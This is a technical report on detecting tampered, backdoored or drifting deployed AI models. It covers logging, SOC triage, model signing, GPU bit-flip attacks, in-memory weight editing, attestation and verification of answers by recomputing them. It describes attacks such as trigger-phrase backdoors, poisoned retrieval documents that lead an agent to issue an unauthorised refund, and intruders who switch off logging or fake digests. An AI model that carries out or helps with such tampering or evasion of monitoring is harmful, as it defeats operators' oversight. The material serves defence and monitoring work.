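# Detecting Compromised or Drifting AI Models in Deployment: Logging, Monitoring and Incident Response

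## What compromise and drift mean for a deployed model

A deployed model is a trained AI model in real use, together with the system prompt, settings, retrieved data, tools and serving software around it. Its behavior can get worse after deployment, and the people who depend on it may not notice for some time. Compromise means an unauthorized change to the model, its data or its configuration. Behavioral drift is a broader term for any change over time in how the deployed model responds, whether or not anyone intended it. An attacker who alters a model usually causes drift, and so does a provider (the organization that supplies the model) that ships a careless update. A backdoor is a hidden behavior that appears only in response to a particular input, called the trigger, so it may cause no drift until someone supplies that input.

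### The parts of a deployed model

At the center are the weights, the numbers that training sets. A language model takes in text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and uses the weights to compute a score, called a logit, for every token that might come next. A formula then turns the scores into probabilities. If z(v) is the logit of token v, its probability is

p(v) = exp(z(v)/T) / Σ exp(z(u)/T),

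where the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary. T is the temperature, one of the sampling settings that an operator chooses. Near zero, the model almost always produces the top-scoring token, and at higher values it picks less likely tokens more often. Somebody who changes T changes the model's behavior without touching the weights.

The system prompt contains standing instructions that the provider or the deployer (the organization that uses the model in a product or process) places before the user's text. Retrieved data are documents that the system looks up and adds to the input, so editing a document can change the answer even when the model stays the same. Memory is text that the system keeps from earlier turns or sessions and adds to later inputs, so editing it can have the same effect. Tools are outside programs that the model can call, and their output affects what the model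 does next. Many systems also have guardrails, which are filters that block or rewrite inputs or outputs.

These parts depend on one another in ways that no software checks. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) gives the example of a document index, which stores each passage as a list of numbers made by a separate embedding model. The index is valid only for that embedding model. If an operator updates the embedding model without rebuilding the index, search results get worse and no error message appears.

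Serving software, which runs the weights on hardware, is the least obvious item. It can affect a model's output because computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Wu and Xu (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, ran 500 questions through identical weights of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, under nine serving configurations and recorded the most likely first token of each answer. Processing questions in batches of 50 instead of singly changed that token on 1.0% of them. Rounding the weights to an 8-bit format changed it on 3.6%. Swapping one implementation of attention (the operation that relates tokens to each other) for a mathematically equivalent one changed it on 8.0% when the arithmetic used a 16-bit format called BF16, and on none at 32-bit precision.

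Wu and Xu also prove that the top token cannot change if the gap between the two highest logits exceeds the difference between the largest and smallest shifts that the new software causes across all the logits. Flips should therefore be concentrated on questions where the model is nearly undecided. For five of the 16-bit configurations, every flip fell on the same 39 near-tied questions. These flips barely change an average score, but a model's decision whether to refuse a request may be one of these near-ties. The percentages come from only the first tokens of one small model's answers to short questions, so they don't show how far whole answers diverge.

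Restarting a server can also change a model's decisions. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) measured how often two models' decisions changed when the serving engine, the batch, the low-level code or only the session was different. For one model in a 4-bit format, restarting the server changed decisions most often. Evaluators often run a compressed model once on one engine and the original once on another, then attribute any difference to the compression. Anyone who looks for tampering by comparing outputs could likewise mistake the effects of a restart or a different engine for tampering.

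Cesarano and Monperrus separate the items on this list that people can read from the model's weights, which they can't. A person can compare a system prompt, tool definition or configuration file with last week's copy and see what changed. Comparing two weight files shows whether they differ, but not what effect the difference has. The readable items are still hard to review because there is so much code. When the two researchers assembled a typical set of 48 open-source projects for building and running AI systems and traced every dependency, they counted 11,508 packages and about 392 million lines of code.

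### Four causes of a bad change

Tampering after training most resembles an ordinary break-in. For example, someone with access to a company's storage could replace the approved weights with a copy retrained to recommend a malicious software package. An attacker can get a similar effect without changing the weights, by editing the system prompt or planting a document in the data the model retrieves. Security writers also use "poisoning" for planted documents, but this report treats them as tampering because they arrive after training.

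A model that was poisoned or backdoored in training is already compromised when it is deployed. *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (Coalition for Secure AI, CoSAI, 2025) lists among its incident types a model that classifies harmful content as safe when the input contains a secret trigger phrase. Only the input changes during such an attack. Checking that the running file matches the approved file will not detect the backdoor, because the approved file contains it. Signed records of how the developer produced the model offer limited protection, since an attacker inside the training cluster can produce a poisoned model with valid records. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that two honest training runs of the same procedure give different weights, so outside parties cannot check the model by repeating the training and comparing results.

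A fault or update on the provider's side can change a deployed model's behavior without any attacker. In April 2026 Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of its coding product to make answers shorter, and found that it made the code worse, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

Input drift is a change in what people send to a system, while the system itself stays the same. For example, a company tests a support assistant on billing questions in English, then opens in Brazil. The assistant starts to receive technical questions in Portuguese and gets more of them wrong.

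In deployment, these all appear as text that reads a little worse or a little differently, even though they are easy to tell apart in theory. Suppose a model begins to refuse more requests. An attacker may have edited its instructions, a trigger phrase may be circulating among users, the provider may have tightened a filter, or customers may be asking about more delicate subjects than they did last month. The refusals would look much the same in each case.

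A decline in quality is harder to trace when changes overlap or affect only some users. Cesarano and Monperrus describe a question-answering system in which, within the same two weeks, one team rebuilds the document index, another tightens a guardrail and a third edits the system prompt. Answers get worse, but the dashboards for speed and errors show no problem. Unless the system recorded which version of each part produced each answer, nobody can tell which change was responsible. Anthropic had a similar problem when three changes affected different users on different dates and together looked like "broad, inconsistent degradation". None of the three was hostile, but a hostile change that affected only some users could be masked by similar noise.

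### What a security operations center does

Many organizations already have a security operations center (SOC), a team that watches their computer systems for attacks and handles the alerts. A SOC's most common tool is a security information and event management (SIEM) system. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) describes a SIEM as a tool that takes in logs, correlates them, checks them against rules and produces alerts for people to sort.

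Suppose an employee's account fails to log in forty times in a minute and then succeeds from a country where the firm has no staff. The login server logs each attempt. The SIEM combines these entries with those from other systems, and a rule that connects the failures to the success raises an alert. An analyst then triages the alert, deciding whether it is real, how serious it is and who should deal with it. If it is real, incident handlers collect evidence, limit the damage, look for the root cause and restore normal operation. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, lists these duties and says the handlers may be staff or an outside firm under contract.

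The routine depends on earlier choices about which logs to collect and what counts as an incident. NCSC's guide for organizations buying SOC services suggests choosing logs with the help of attack trees, which are diagrams of the routes an attacker might take. If the trees don't include a change in a model's behavior, the SOC will probably have no record of such a change. NIST uses "incident" mainly for events that endanger information or systems "without lawful authority", or that break security rules. A provider has the authority to ship an update, so if a bad one harms the deployer, the SOC may reasonably say that dealing with the harm is someone else's responsibility.

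One assumption that SOC practice also carries over from ordinary software is that behavior repeats, so an analyst who suspects a fault enters the same input again and expects the same result. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI outputs are typically non-deterministic. A bad answer that fails to reappear therefore proves little. The assumption can hold under controlled conditions. When Wu and Xu reran 25 prompts under each of their nine configurations, every configuration reproduced its own logits exactly. But they controlled the batches, while a busy server groups each request with whatever others arrive.

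In an AI system, analysts may also not find the faulty component they expect. Ordinary programs tend to fail with an error message that identifies the broken part, whereas AI systems keep running and return plausible text. Even an engineer who has traced the problem to the weights will not find a faulty line of code there.

Developers can correct a system prompt or a software package by editing its text, but a fault in the weights is harder to patch. They can go back to an earlier version, train further and risk new side effects, or build a guardrail around the problem. Customers who reach a model through an API, an interface that lets their software send requests to the provider's servers, may have even fewer choices. They can restore their own prompts and filters, but these were tuned to the previous model, and, as Cesarano and Monperrus stress, customers cannot restore that model if the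 provider no longer serves it.

### Who can observe what

How much an organization can find out depends heavily on its access to the model. White-box access means being able to inspect a model's weights and internal activity, while black-box access means seeing only its inputs and outputs. Some APIs give slightly more than black-box access because they also return log probabilities (logprobs), the logarithms of the probabilities p(v) above. The table compares a developer that serves its own model, a company that downloads open weights and runs them itself, and a customer that uses an API.

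| | Developer serving its own model | Company hosting open weights | Customer using an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data and training records | Yes | Only what the developer published | Only what the developer published |
| Weights and internal activity | Yes | Yes | No |
| Serving software and hardware | Yes | Yes | Usually no more than a model name or version |
| System prompt and sampling settings | Its own, and those that customers send | Yes | Those it sets, but not the provider's hidden ones |
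| Log probabilities | Yes | Yes | Only if the API returns them |
| Retrieved documents, memory and tools | What passes through its servers | Yes, if it also builds the product | Yes, apart from any that the provider runs |
| Inputs and outputs | Traffic from all customers, within privacy limits | Its own traffic | Its own traffic |

Developers, hosts and providers have "only partial information", a phrase Rao and colleagues take from earlier work on the subject. The developer could in principle search its training data for poison, but it may never learn that a customer's document index has gone stale. The hosting company can examine the weights but may not know how they were produced. An API customer knows its own users and documents best, but it has to infer everything about the model from the answers. It therefore cannot use a detection method that needs access to the model's internal activity,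 however well the method performs, unless the provider runs it on the customer's behalf.

### Baselines and error rates

All detection starts from a baseline, a record of the model's normal behavior to compare with later behavior. A good baseline includes several recordings, made across restarts and busy periods, to show how much variation is normal. If an operator records a model's answers only once, on one server, and compares them with answers from a different serving setup, the results above suggest that a few percent may differ even when nothing is wrong. A model that was already poisoned when the operator recorded the baseline will still match it.

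The detection rate is the share of bad cases that a detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Most detectors produce a score, and the operator picks the threshold above which a score raises an alert. A lower threshold catches more bad cases but raises more false alarms, so a detection rate is not very informative without its false-positive rate.

Rare events make the false-positive rate matter more than most people expect. If p is the share of cases that are bad, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, then the share of alerts that are genuine is

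d·p / (d·p + f·(1 − p)).

Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, 100 of them malicious, and its detector has a 95% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate. The detector flags 95 of the malicious requests and 9,999 harmless ones, so an analyst opens about 106 alerts for each real one. With a false-positive rate of 0.01%, roughly half the alerts would be real. It also matters whether the rate is per file or per request. A team that scans one new model file a month can tolerate a 1% false-positive rate per file, since it will get a false alarm about once in eight years. At 1% per request, the same team would get thousands of false alarms a day from this service.

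## What gets logged when a model runs

A detector can compare a model's behavior with a baseline only if the system kept records of that behavior, known as telemetry. Rerunning a request may not produce the same answer, so whatever the system didn't record is often lost. CoSAI therefore recommends keeping the model's raw output, the system prompt, the user's prompts and any other parameters.

### The CoSAI list

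CoSAI's framework describes twelve attributes as essential for detecting threats and responding to incidents. The table lists the question each one helps investigators answer, along with its main weakness.

| Attribute | Question it answers | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| timestamp | When did this happen, and in what order? | Clocks on different servers may disagree |
| identity | Which person or program acted? | An agent acts for a user, so one name is not enough |
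| prompt_text | What did the model receive? | It may leave out the system prompt |
| completion_text | What did the model answer? | It doesn't explain the answer |
| model_name/version | Which model was supposed to answer? | A replaced file can keep the old name |
| token_usage | How much text went in and out? | Heavy legitimate use can look like abuse |
| latency_ms | How long did the answer take? | Busy servers are slow too |
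| retrieved_docs | Which documents did the system look up? | Someone may have edited them since |
| tool_calls | What did the agent do outside the model? | A tool's name says little without its inputs and results |
| confidence_score | How sure was the model? | Many language model services return no such score |
| drift_metrics | Has behavior shifted over time? | They describe many requests, not one |
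| trace_id/session_id | Which records belong together? | Every component has to pass the ID along |

CoSAI expects the model's logged name and version to help detect unauthorized swapping, but this works only if the new model has a different name or version. An intruder who overwrites the weights file leaves both unchanged. Overwriting the file would change its digest, a short fingerprint computed from its contents, but CoSAI's list of what to log doesn't include one.

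Sampling settings are also missing. Suppose the two most likely next tokens have logits that differ by 2. Ignoring all other tokens, a model at temperature 0.2 picks the less likely one about once in 22,000 times. At temperature 1.2, it does so about once in six. Someone could therefore make the answers erratic by raising the temperature, and the recorded name and version would still be correct.

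CoSAI partly covers this elsewhere in the same framework, where it tells organizations to keep versions of system prompts and configurations and to track all model versions and parameters. It also describes the twelve attributes as only "some of" the essential ones. But a team that built its logs from those twelve alone would have no field for the settings.

The confidence score suits a classifier, such as one that labels a payment as fraud with a probability of 0.97. A language model computes a probability for each token and none for the answer as a whole. If the API returns log probabilities, an operator can average them over the n tokens of an answer:

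average logprob = (1/n) Σ log p(token i).

This average measures how predictable the wording was, not whether the answer is correct. It can be high for a false statement made in stock phrases and low for a correct answer that could have been worded many ways. An operator may still find it useful for comparing a model with itself over time.

Drift metrics are calculated from many requests and a baseline, so they don't belong in the record of a single request. They are better stored separately, with the dates they cover.

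I would also add the serving software and its number format, given the changes in output that Wu and Xu measured with identical weights.

CoSAI's broader telemetry categories include a log of deployments, updates, shutdowns and failures. An investigator can use this log to check whether answers got worse just after somebody changed the system.

### Common formats

A SIEM rule refers to fields by name, so it works across products only if those products use the same names. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes shared field names for telemetry from many kinds of software. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a start and an end. Spans that share a trace ID form a trace, which follows one request through several components.

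OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* fills some of the gaps in CoSAI's list. It has fields for temperature and other sampling settings, and it records the model the customer requested separately from the model that generated the response. In its example, a request for "gpt-4" gets a response from "gpt-4-0613". But both fields contain names, and there is no field for a digest of the weights. The provider field can also be wrong, because many companies accept requests in OpenAI's format and the logging software may be unable to identify whose server replied.

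These conventions are still changing. Wang (2026) reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026 and that, on August 21, they still had "Development" status and no official release. In early December, OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, a notice on the old page, directed readers to the new repository.

Renaming a log field can break detection without any visible error. According to Greptime (2026), version 1.37 of OpenTelemetry's conventions replaced the field "gen_ai.system" with "gen_ai.provider.name". A rule that searches for the old name will miss records that use the new one. OpenTelemetry told developers of existing logging software to keep the older version as the default, so one company's logs may well contain both names. Some products use neither name. *OpenTelemetry Gen AI Semantic Conventions Support*, a post on the software company Vercel's community forum, describes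 a Vercel toolkit that logged prompts under its own field names, which outside monitoring tools could not read without an adapter.

The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) is a common format for security logs, so it is closer to what a SOC already uses. AWS's *OCSF Achieves ITU Support* reports that version 1.8.0, released on March 16, 2026, added fields for AI operations, including token counts and the roles of participants in an exchange. lmodel's *Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF)*, a machine-readable copy of the schema, was already following a development version of 1.9.0 in May.

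The new fields extend existing kinds of event. lmodel lists API calls, data store operations and the activity of running programs. A SOC can therefore treat a model call as an API event with extra fields, and connect it to the logins and file changes the SOC already tracks.

AWS expected the International Telecommunication Union, a UN body, to ratify OCSF as a standard by June 2026. It reports that the maintainers of OCSF and OpenTelemetry have started working together. AWS counts more than 1,280 contributors to OCSF, but its post gives no figure for how many organizations log model calls with the format. For now, deployers would be wise to store the OCSF version with each record and retest their SIEM rules after every upgrade.

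### What cloud services record by default

Cloud platforms generally keep an audit trail, which records who used a service and when, separate from logs of prompts and answers. As of 2025, Amazon Bedrock, which hosts models from several developers, logged prompts and answers only if the customer turned this on. Amazon's audit trail, CloudTrail, recorded model calls by default, but not their text. Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure recorded administrative changes automatically, but customers had to enable more detailed logs of model use.

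An intruder with enough access may switch logging off before doing anything else. On Bedrock, changing the prompt-logging settings requires an API call, which CloudTrail records. A SOC can set an alert for that call without reading any prompts. The alert is more dependable if the audit trail goes to a separate account that the AI system's administrators can't edit.

### One request, reconstructed

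Suppose a shop uses an AI agent for customer support. The shop's policy is to give a €20 voucher for a late parcel, but an accountant notices that the agent refunded a whole €480 order. The shop's log contains the following record. It combines CoSAI's attributes with OpenTelemetry's settings, and adds a system prompt version and a document digest.

| Field | Recorded value | What is lost without it |
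|---|---|---|
| Time | November 3, 14:02:07 UTC | The order of events |
| Identities | Customer 1841; agent account "support" | Who got the money, and whose permissions allowed it |
| Trace ID | 7f3a | The link between the refund and the document |
| Model requested and model that answered | "assistant"; "assistant-october" | A sign that the provider changed the model |
| Temperature | 0.2 | The setting needed for a fair rerun |
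| System prompt | Version 37 | Evidence of a change in the instructions |
| User's message | A request for compensation for a late parcel | Evidence of whether the customer manipulated the agent |
| Retrieved document | doc_381; relevance 0.91; digest b02e | Proof of which version the system retrieved |
| Tool call | issue_refund; order 7725; €480; accepted | The amount, and whether the payment succeeded |
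| Answer | A confirmation of the full refund | What the agent told the customer |

The investigator starts from the payment, finds its trace ID and works back. The customer's message is harmless, and the system prompt is the approved version. The digest of doc_381, the refund policy, doesn't match the digest of the approved copy. The document store's history shows that someone using a former contractor's account edited the policy on November 2 and restored it on November 4.

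Without the digest, the investigator would probably open doc_381, find the correct €20 rule and wrongly conclude that the model had ignored it. The shop might then complain to its model provider while the intruder still had access. A digest proves only that the text was different, so the shop also needs old versions of its documents to see what the text was.

Losing the trace ID would do similar damage. The logs would still contain the refund, the model call and the document search, but on a busy day nobody could be sure which search led to which refund. Rao and colleagues list logging across distributed infrastructure as one of the challenges of monitoring AI systems.

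Even the full record does not prove that the edited policy caused the refund. The shop could test this by disconnecting the payment tool and rerunning the request many times with each version of the document. If the agent tries to give full refunds only with the edited version, that is strong evidence that the edit was the cause.

With OpenTelemetry's default settings, the shop's log could record that the agent searched a document store, called a model and ran issue_refund, along with the times, token counts and temperature. It would omit the messages, the tool's inputs and results, and the ID of the retrieved document, because all of these are opt-in.

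### Full logging and privacy

OpenTelemetry leaves out the text of prompts and answers because it is often large and likely to contain personal information. Its conventions also mention storage costs, regulation and the need to give different people access to operational data and user data. Storing every prompt is also a security risk, because people tell chatbots about their health, debts and employers' secrets, which makes the stored prompts valuable to the intruders that the logs are meant to detect.

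The argument for keeping the text is that investigators often need it. OpenObserve, which sells monitoring software, points out that engineers can usually fix a slow database query without reading the data, but usually have to read the prompt and response when a model answers badly. Keeping the full text also lets deployers search for problems that are discovered later. If researchers publish a backdoor's trigger phrase in June, a deployer that kept its prompts can check whether anyone used the phrase in May.

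OpenTelemetry recommends that large or sensitive production systems store the text elsewhere and put only a reference to it in the span. A SOC analyst can then work with times, tool names and token counts, and request the text when an alert justifies it. This limits who reads the prompts, but the organization still holds them.

Redaction removes names, account numbers and similar details before storage, which reduces the harm from a leak. But automated redaction misses some details and may delete evidence. For example, it would remove a trigger that looks like an account number. Truncating long messages can also delete evidence, since an attacker can put instructions at the end of a long document.

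Sampling keeps only some requests. If a system keeps a random share s of its requests, the chance that it keeps at least one of k malicious requests is

1 − (1 − s)^k.

At a 1% sampling rate, the chance of logging at least one malicious request is 1% if there is only one, 63% if there are 100 and 95% if there are 300. Sampling is therefore adequate for measuring broad drift but poor for investigating a rare attack. OpenTelemetry recommends making certain fields available when a span begins, so that software can decide whether to keep it. These fields include the model and the server but not the answer. A system that waits until the request is finished can keep every trace with an unusual tool call, but it has to hold all traces for a short time.

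Aggregate analysis replaces individual texts with summary statistics, such as the share of requests about billing or the share the model refused. Few people would object to a company keeping these statistics, and they can reveal a bad update that affects many users. They are nearly useless for detecting a backdoor that someone triggers 20 times in a million requests, because even if every trigger caused a refusal, the refusal rate would rise by only 0.002 percentage points.

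Under a zero-retention contract, the provider agrees not to store a customer's prompts and answers after processing them, sometimes with exceptions. A hospital or law firm may be unable to use a model without one. The provider can still run automatic checks while it handles a request, but it can't search old traffic when it learns of a new attack. Unless the customer keeps its own copy, neither side will have the text when something goes wrong.

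The best balance for most deployers is probably to keep settings, versions, digests and tool names for every request, and to store the text separately for a shorter time. Investigators could extend that time for requests connected to an alert. If the text is too sensitive to store at all, some incidents will remain unexplained.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires logs for AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. Some are high-risk because of their use, such as systems for screening job applicants, and others because they are part of a regulated product, such as a medical device. An ordinary shopping assistant is usually in neither group.

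Article 12 requires that high-risk systems be technically able to record events automatically over their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, so it does not generally require a deployer to store every prompt. Flux Point Studios, a software vendor, reads "lifetime" as running until the system is decommissioned, even if the operator changes vendors or moves its database.

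Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers. Other laws, particularly data protection law, can change either period. Six months may be too short for investigating a backdoor that goes unnoticed for a year.

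None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026 for many high-risk systems, but the EU delayed them with an amendment to the Act, which entered into force on July 27, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. They now start on December 2, 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and on August 2, 2028 for those connected to regulated products, according to the official text on EUR-Lex. The amended *Article 113* gives the first date, and European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, confirms both.

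The amendment doesn't change the wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26, but it can reduce the number of systems they apply to. The European Commission may limit Articles 12 and 19 for some products if other EU laws protect people at least as well, and it has until August 2, 2027 to specify which products. Systems of a type and model already on the market before the new dates also don't have to meet the additional duties unless their design changes significantly.

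One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards, which would tell companies in detail how to comply. European Parliament Research found that by October 2026 only one of the standards for high-risk systems had been published, and it dealt with quality management.

The amendment also lets the EU's AI Office order the operator of a system under its supervision to retain any data the Office considers necessary to check compliance, whether or not the system is high-risk. The systems it supervises include many that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. An order can preserve only logs that still exist, so prompts that the operator never recorded remain unavailable.

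## Checking that the approved model is the one running

The model name in a log entry doesn't prove which model answered. Operators can get stronger evidence by checking the contents of the model files, the weights in memory or the model's answers.

### How a signature ties a model to its publisher

The hash function SHA-256, for example, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit digest. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same digest. But a digest stored beside the file offers little protection, since anyone who can replace the file can replace the digest too.

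A digital signature closes that gap. The publisher keeps a private key secret and shares a matching public key. Only the private key can produce a signature that passes a check with the public key.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, maintains a format for signing AI models called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. A model is usually a folder containing weights, a configuration file and a tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens. The signing software computes a digest for each file, lists the file names and digests in a manifest, and signs the manifest. It saves the signed manifest in a separate file, so the model itself doesn't change.

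Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) recommends signing the whole list rather than each file, because people could otherwise combine validly signed files that the publisher never meant to go together. In its example with a small IBM model, someone signs the folder and then deletes its configuration file, and verification fails even though the weights are intact.

To verify a model, the recipient's software checks the signature on the manifest, then recomputes the digests of the files on disk and compares them with the signed ones. The recipient also has to specify whose signature to expect, because an attacker can sign a malicious model with their own key and produce a valid signature. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the documentation of the main OMS tool, gives no default signer. In a July 2026 podcast, OpenSSF's *Signing the Future* (2026), project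 lead Mihai Maruseac described security researchers who had uploaded malicious "Llama" models to the sharing site Hugging Face to show that a model's name doesn't prove where it came from.

Private keys can leak, so Sigstore, an open-source signing service, avoids long-lived keys by issuing a short-lived certificate to a person or program that logs in. It records each signing in a public log that allows additions but no deletions, so a publisher can watch for signatures it didn't make.

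The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) recommends signing a model as early as possible, because an insider could alter it between training and publication. It advises users to verify the signature right after download and, ideally, again just before loading the model into memory. A single check at download would miss tampering by an intruder who later gets into the company's own storage.

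### Who signs, and who checks

Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalog, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. It signs just before publication, so these signatures can't reveal tampering earlier in its pipeline. A report by OpenSSF's AI/ML WG (2026), the working group behind OMS, lists IBM and Cohere as adopters. IBM signs its Granite models, but its *Granite trust, safety and security* still calls model signing "an experimental feature" that might change in incompatible ways.

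Progress at Kaggle, Google's model-sharing site, is harder to judge. Maruseac said that Kaggle's upload software generates signatures and its servers verify them, but an OpenSSF case study calls the work a prototype. Maruseac also said that automatic checks might be added in the future to PyTorch, the software that loads many models.

Much less is known about how many users verify signatures. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces a tool that checks models in Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines. But the abstract of *No Unsigned Models in My Cluster*, a June 2026 talk at DevConf.CZ, says that AI models "almost never" get signed and verified. This is the speaker's impression, not a survey finding, but it is consistent with how few publishers the working group can name.

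### What a valid signature leaves open

A signature shows who signed a set of files and that the files haven't changed since. A model poisoned before signing still passes the signature check. Ordinary software has the same weakness. In the SolarWinds attack of 2020, intruders planted a backdoor while the company was building its product, and the company then signed and shipped the compromised product. Customers should still scan signed models for malicious code. Inspecting weights for backdoors is a separate and harder problem.

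Publishers can also sign statements about how they made a model or how it scored on a test. The Coalition for Secure AI suggests that if a model turns out to be biased, auditors could use these statements to find the data or training step that caused the bias. But the auditors would have to trust the publisher to sign only accurate statements.

An intruder can also pass a signature check by restoring an old version of the model. If a provider fixes a dangerous flaw in version 5, for example, its signature on version 4 is still valid. Deployers should check the publisher's identity and also compare the model's digest with a list of versions they currently approve. Whenever they compress or fine-tune a model, they need a new digest, and preferably a new signature, because the original signature doesn't cover the new files.

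### From disk into memory

Most large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own memory. Once the serving software has loaded the weights there, the file on disk no longer affects the answers, so a check of the file may miss changes to the weights in use. The check can also be slow. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports that hashing GPT2-XL, a model with about 1.6 billion weights, takes up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor. At that rate, a model 100 times larger would take over 40 minutes, although hashing its files in parallel would shorten this. Some systems also load weights straight from storage into GPU memory, so the ordinary processor never handles them.

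Sentry hashes the weights on the GPU after they arrive. It splits them into blocks, hashes the blocks in parallel, then hashes the results in pairs until one digest remains. Gan and Ghodsi measured speeds up to 269 times that of their CPU baseline, which makes it practical to check the weights at every load. However, their threat model covers only tampering before the weights reach the GPU.

Weights can also change after loading. One method is Rowhammer, in which a program accesses certain rows of a memory chip so rapidly that bits in neighboring rows flip. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) used it on an NVIDIA A6000 to attack five image-recognition models run by another user of the same GPU. In the most damaging of 50 attempts per model, one flipped bit cut average accuracy from 71% to about 0.1%.

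A single bit can do this because the 16-bit format these models used stores the exponent in five bits, and changing the highest of them from 0 to 1 usually multiplies the weight by 2^16, or 65,536. A weight of 0.01 becomes about 655, which overwhelms the other values in the calculation. Flips in the less important bits had almost no effect. An operator would quickly notice a model that gets everything wrong, so this experiment is better evidence of sabotage than of a hidden change. The researchers found no flips on the A100, a data center GPU with a different kind of memory, though they tried only a limited set of access patterns.

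The usual defense is error-correcting memory (ECC), which stores extra bits so that the hardware can repair one flipped bit in a small block and detect two. On the A6000, enabling ECC stopped the 2025 attack, but it used about 6.5% of memory and slowed AI programs by 3% to 10%.

ECC did not stop the next attack, *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026). With ECC off, it produced up to 23,500 times as many bit flips as the earlier attack, and with ECC on it could still crash an A6000 GPU about once an hour. Three flips in one block could get past the correction and corrupt data silently. The team also gained administrator-level control of the machine. They tested ECC directly on only the A6000, because the cloud provider that rented them the other GPUs didn't let them turn it on. NVIDIA updated its guidance in August 2026, according to an advisory from OSG (2026), a research computing network.

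ECC still helps with detection because NVIDIA's GPUs count the errors they correct. A sudden rise in that count could mean either failing hardware or an attack, so a SOC could collect it alongside its other telemetry. Not sharing GPUs with strangers prevents the setup in the 2025 experiment, where the attacker used the same GPU as the victim, but it doesn't help if the attacker is already running a program on the same machine.

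An intruder who can run code inside the serving program has no need for Rowhammer and can edit the weights directly. In 2022 Meng and colleagues published a method called ROME, for rank-one model editing, that changes what a language model produces about one fact. It replaces a weight matrix W in a middle layer with

W′ = W + u·vᵀ,

where the vector v roughly selects the subject and u carries the new answer. Most other answers change little. Stojaczyk and Tinoco (2026), in *Hands Off*, reproduced such an edit with a malicious software library that altered a small model in GPU memory while its file stayed the same. They work for Stealthium, which sells a detector for this, and the post is a laboratory demonstration. It gives no reason to think such attacks are common, but the mechanism is sound, and a digest of the file would miss it.

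### Repeated digests and attestation

Weights normally stay fixed while a model is answering requests, so an operator can hash them in memory at intervals and treat any change as suspicious. The reference digest should come from the weights in memory after a trusted load, since the serving software may have converted or divided them. False alarms should be rare if the operator accounts for planned updates. An intruder who controls the machine is harder to deal with, since they could restore the original weights before each check or report the expected digest.

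Hardware attestation is meant to make reports harder to fake. As a machine starts, the hardware computes digests of the firmware and software being loaded and signs them with a key that ordinary programs can't read. A remote verifier compares the digests with approved values and can withhold data or decryption keys from a machine that doesn't match. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) combines GPU hashing with Intel's version of this technology, so that the hardware attests to the environment in which the model check runs.

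Attestation mainly covers what the machine loaded and its configuration. If a flaw in an approved program lets an attacker edit the weights an hour after start-up, the start-up measurements will still match. Attestation can also raise false alarms. In an advisory about some of its Hopper GPUs, NVIDIA explains that attestation can fail because a repair that permanently switched off a faulty part of the memory changed the measurements. A SOC that receives such an alert needs to check the repair history before assuming an attack.

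### Recomputing a sample of answers

A trusted party with a copy of the approved weights can rerun a random sample of logged requests and check whether the approved model would have produced the recorded text. The provider must not know in advance which requests that party will choose, or it could use the approved model only for those.

*Hawkeye* (2026) warns that even a correct rerun may not match the original bit for bit because of rounding differences, and small discrepancies can accumulate. A checker can tolerate this variation or try to eliminate it.

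*DiFR* (2025) takes the tolerant approach. Language models usually choose tokens with the help of random numbers, which software generates from a starting value called a seed. If the checker knows the seed, it can reproduce the same random numbers. In one common sampling method, the software adds a random number g(v) to each token's scaled logit and picks the token with the highest total. A checker can then measure how far the recorded token t fell short of the approved model's choice:

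m = max over v of [z(v)/T + g(v)] − [z(t)/T + g(t)].

If the tokens agree, m is zero. If two tokens had totals of 4.10 and 4.08, a rounding difference could easily swap their order, and m would be 0.02. An m of 3 is much harder to explain by rounding. The checker calculates each step from the text the provider actually returned, so one harmless swap early in the answer doesn't invalidate the rest of the comparison.

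DiFR detected a model whose weights had been rounded to 4 bits with an AUC above 0.999, using at most 300 output tokens. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen bad sample gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen good one, not a false-positive rate. Even with an AUC of 0.999, one honest sample in 1,000 could score as more suspicious than every bad one. A team checking 10,000 samples a day would then get about ten false alarms daily that no threshold could remove without missing every bad sample.

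The method adds no computation when the provider generates the answer. The checker has to run the model, but it can process all the tokens of a finished answer together, which is usually faster than generating them one at a time. Checking 1% of traffic should therefore add about 1% or less to the computing bill. The developers also released an add-on for vLLM, a popular serving program.

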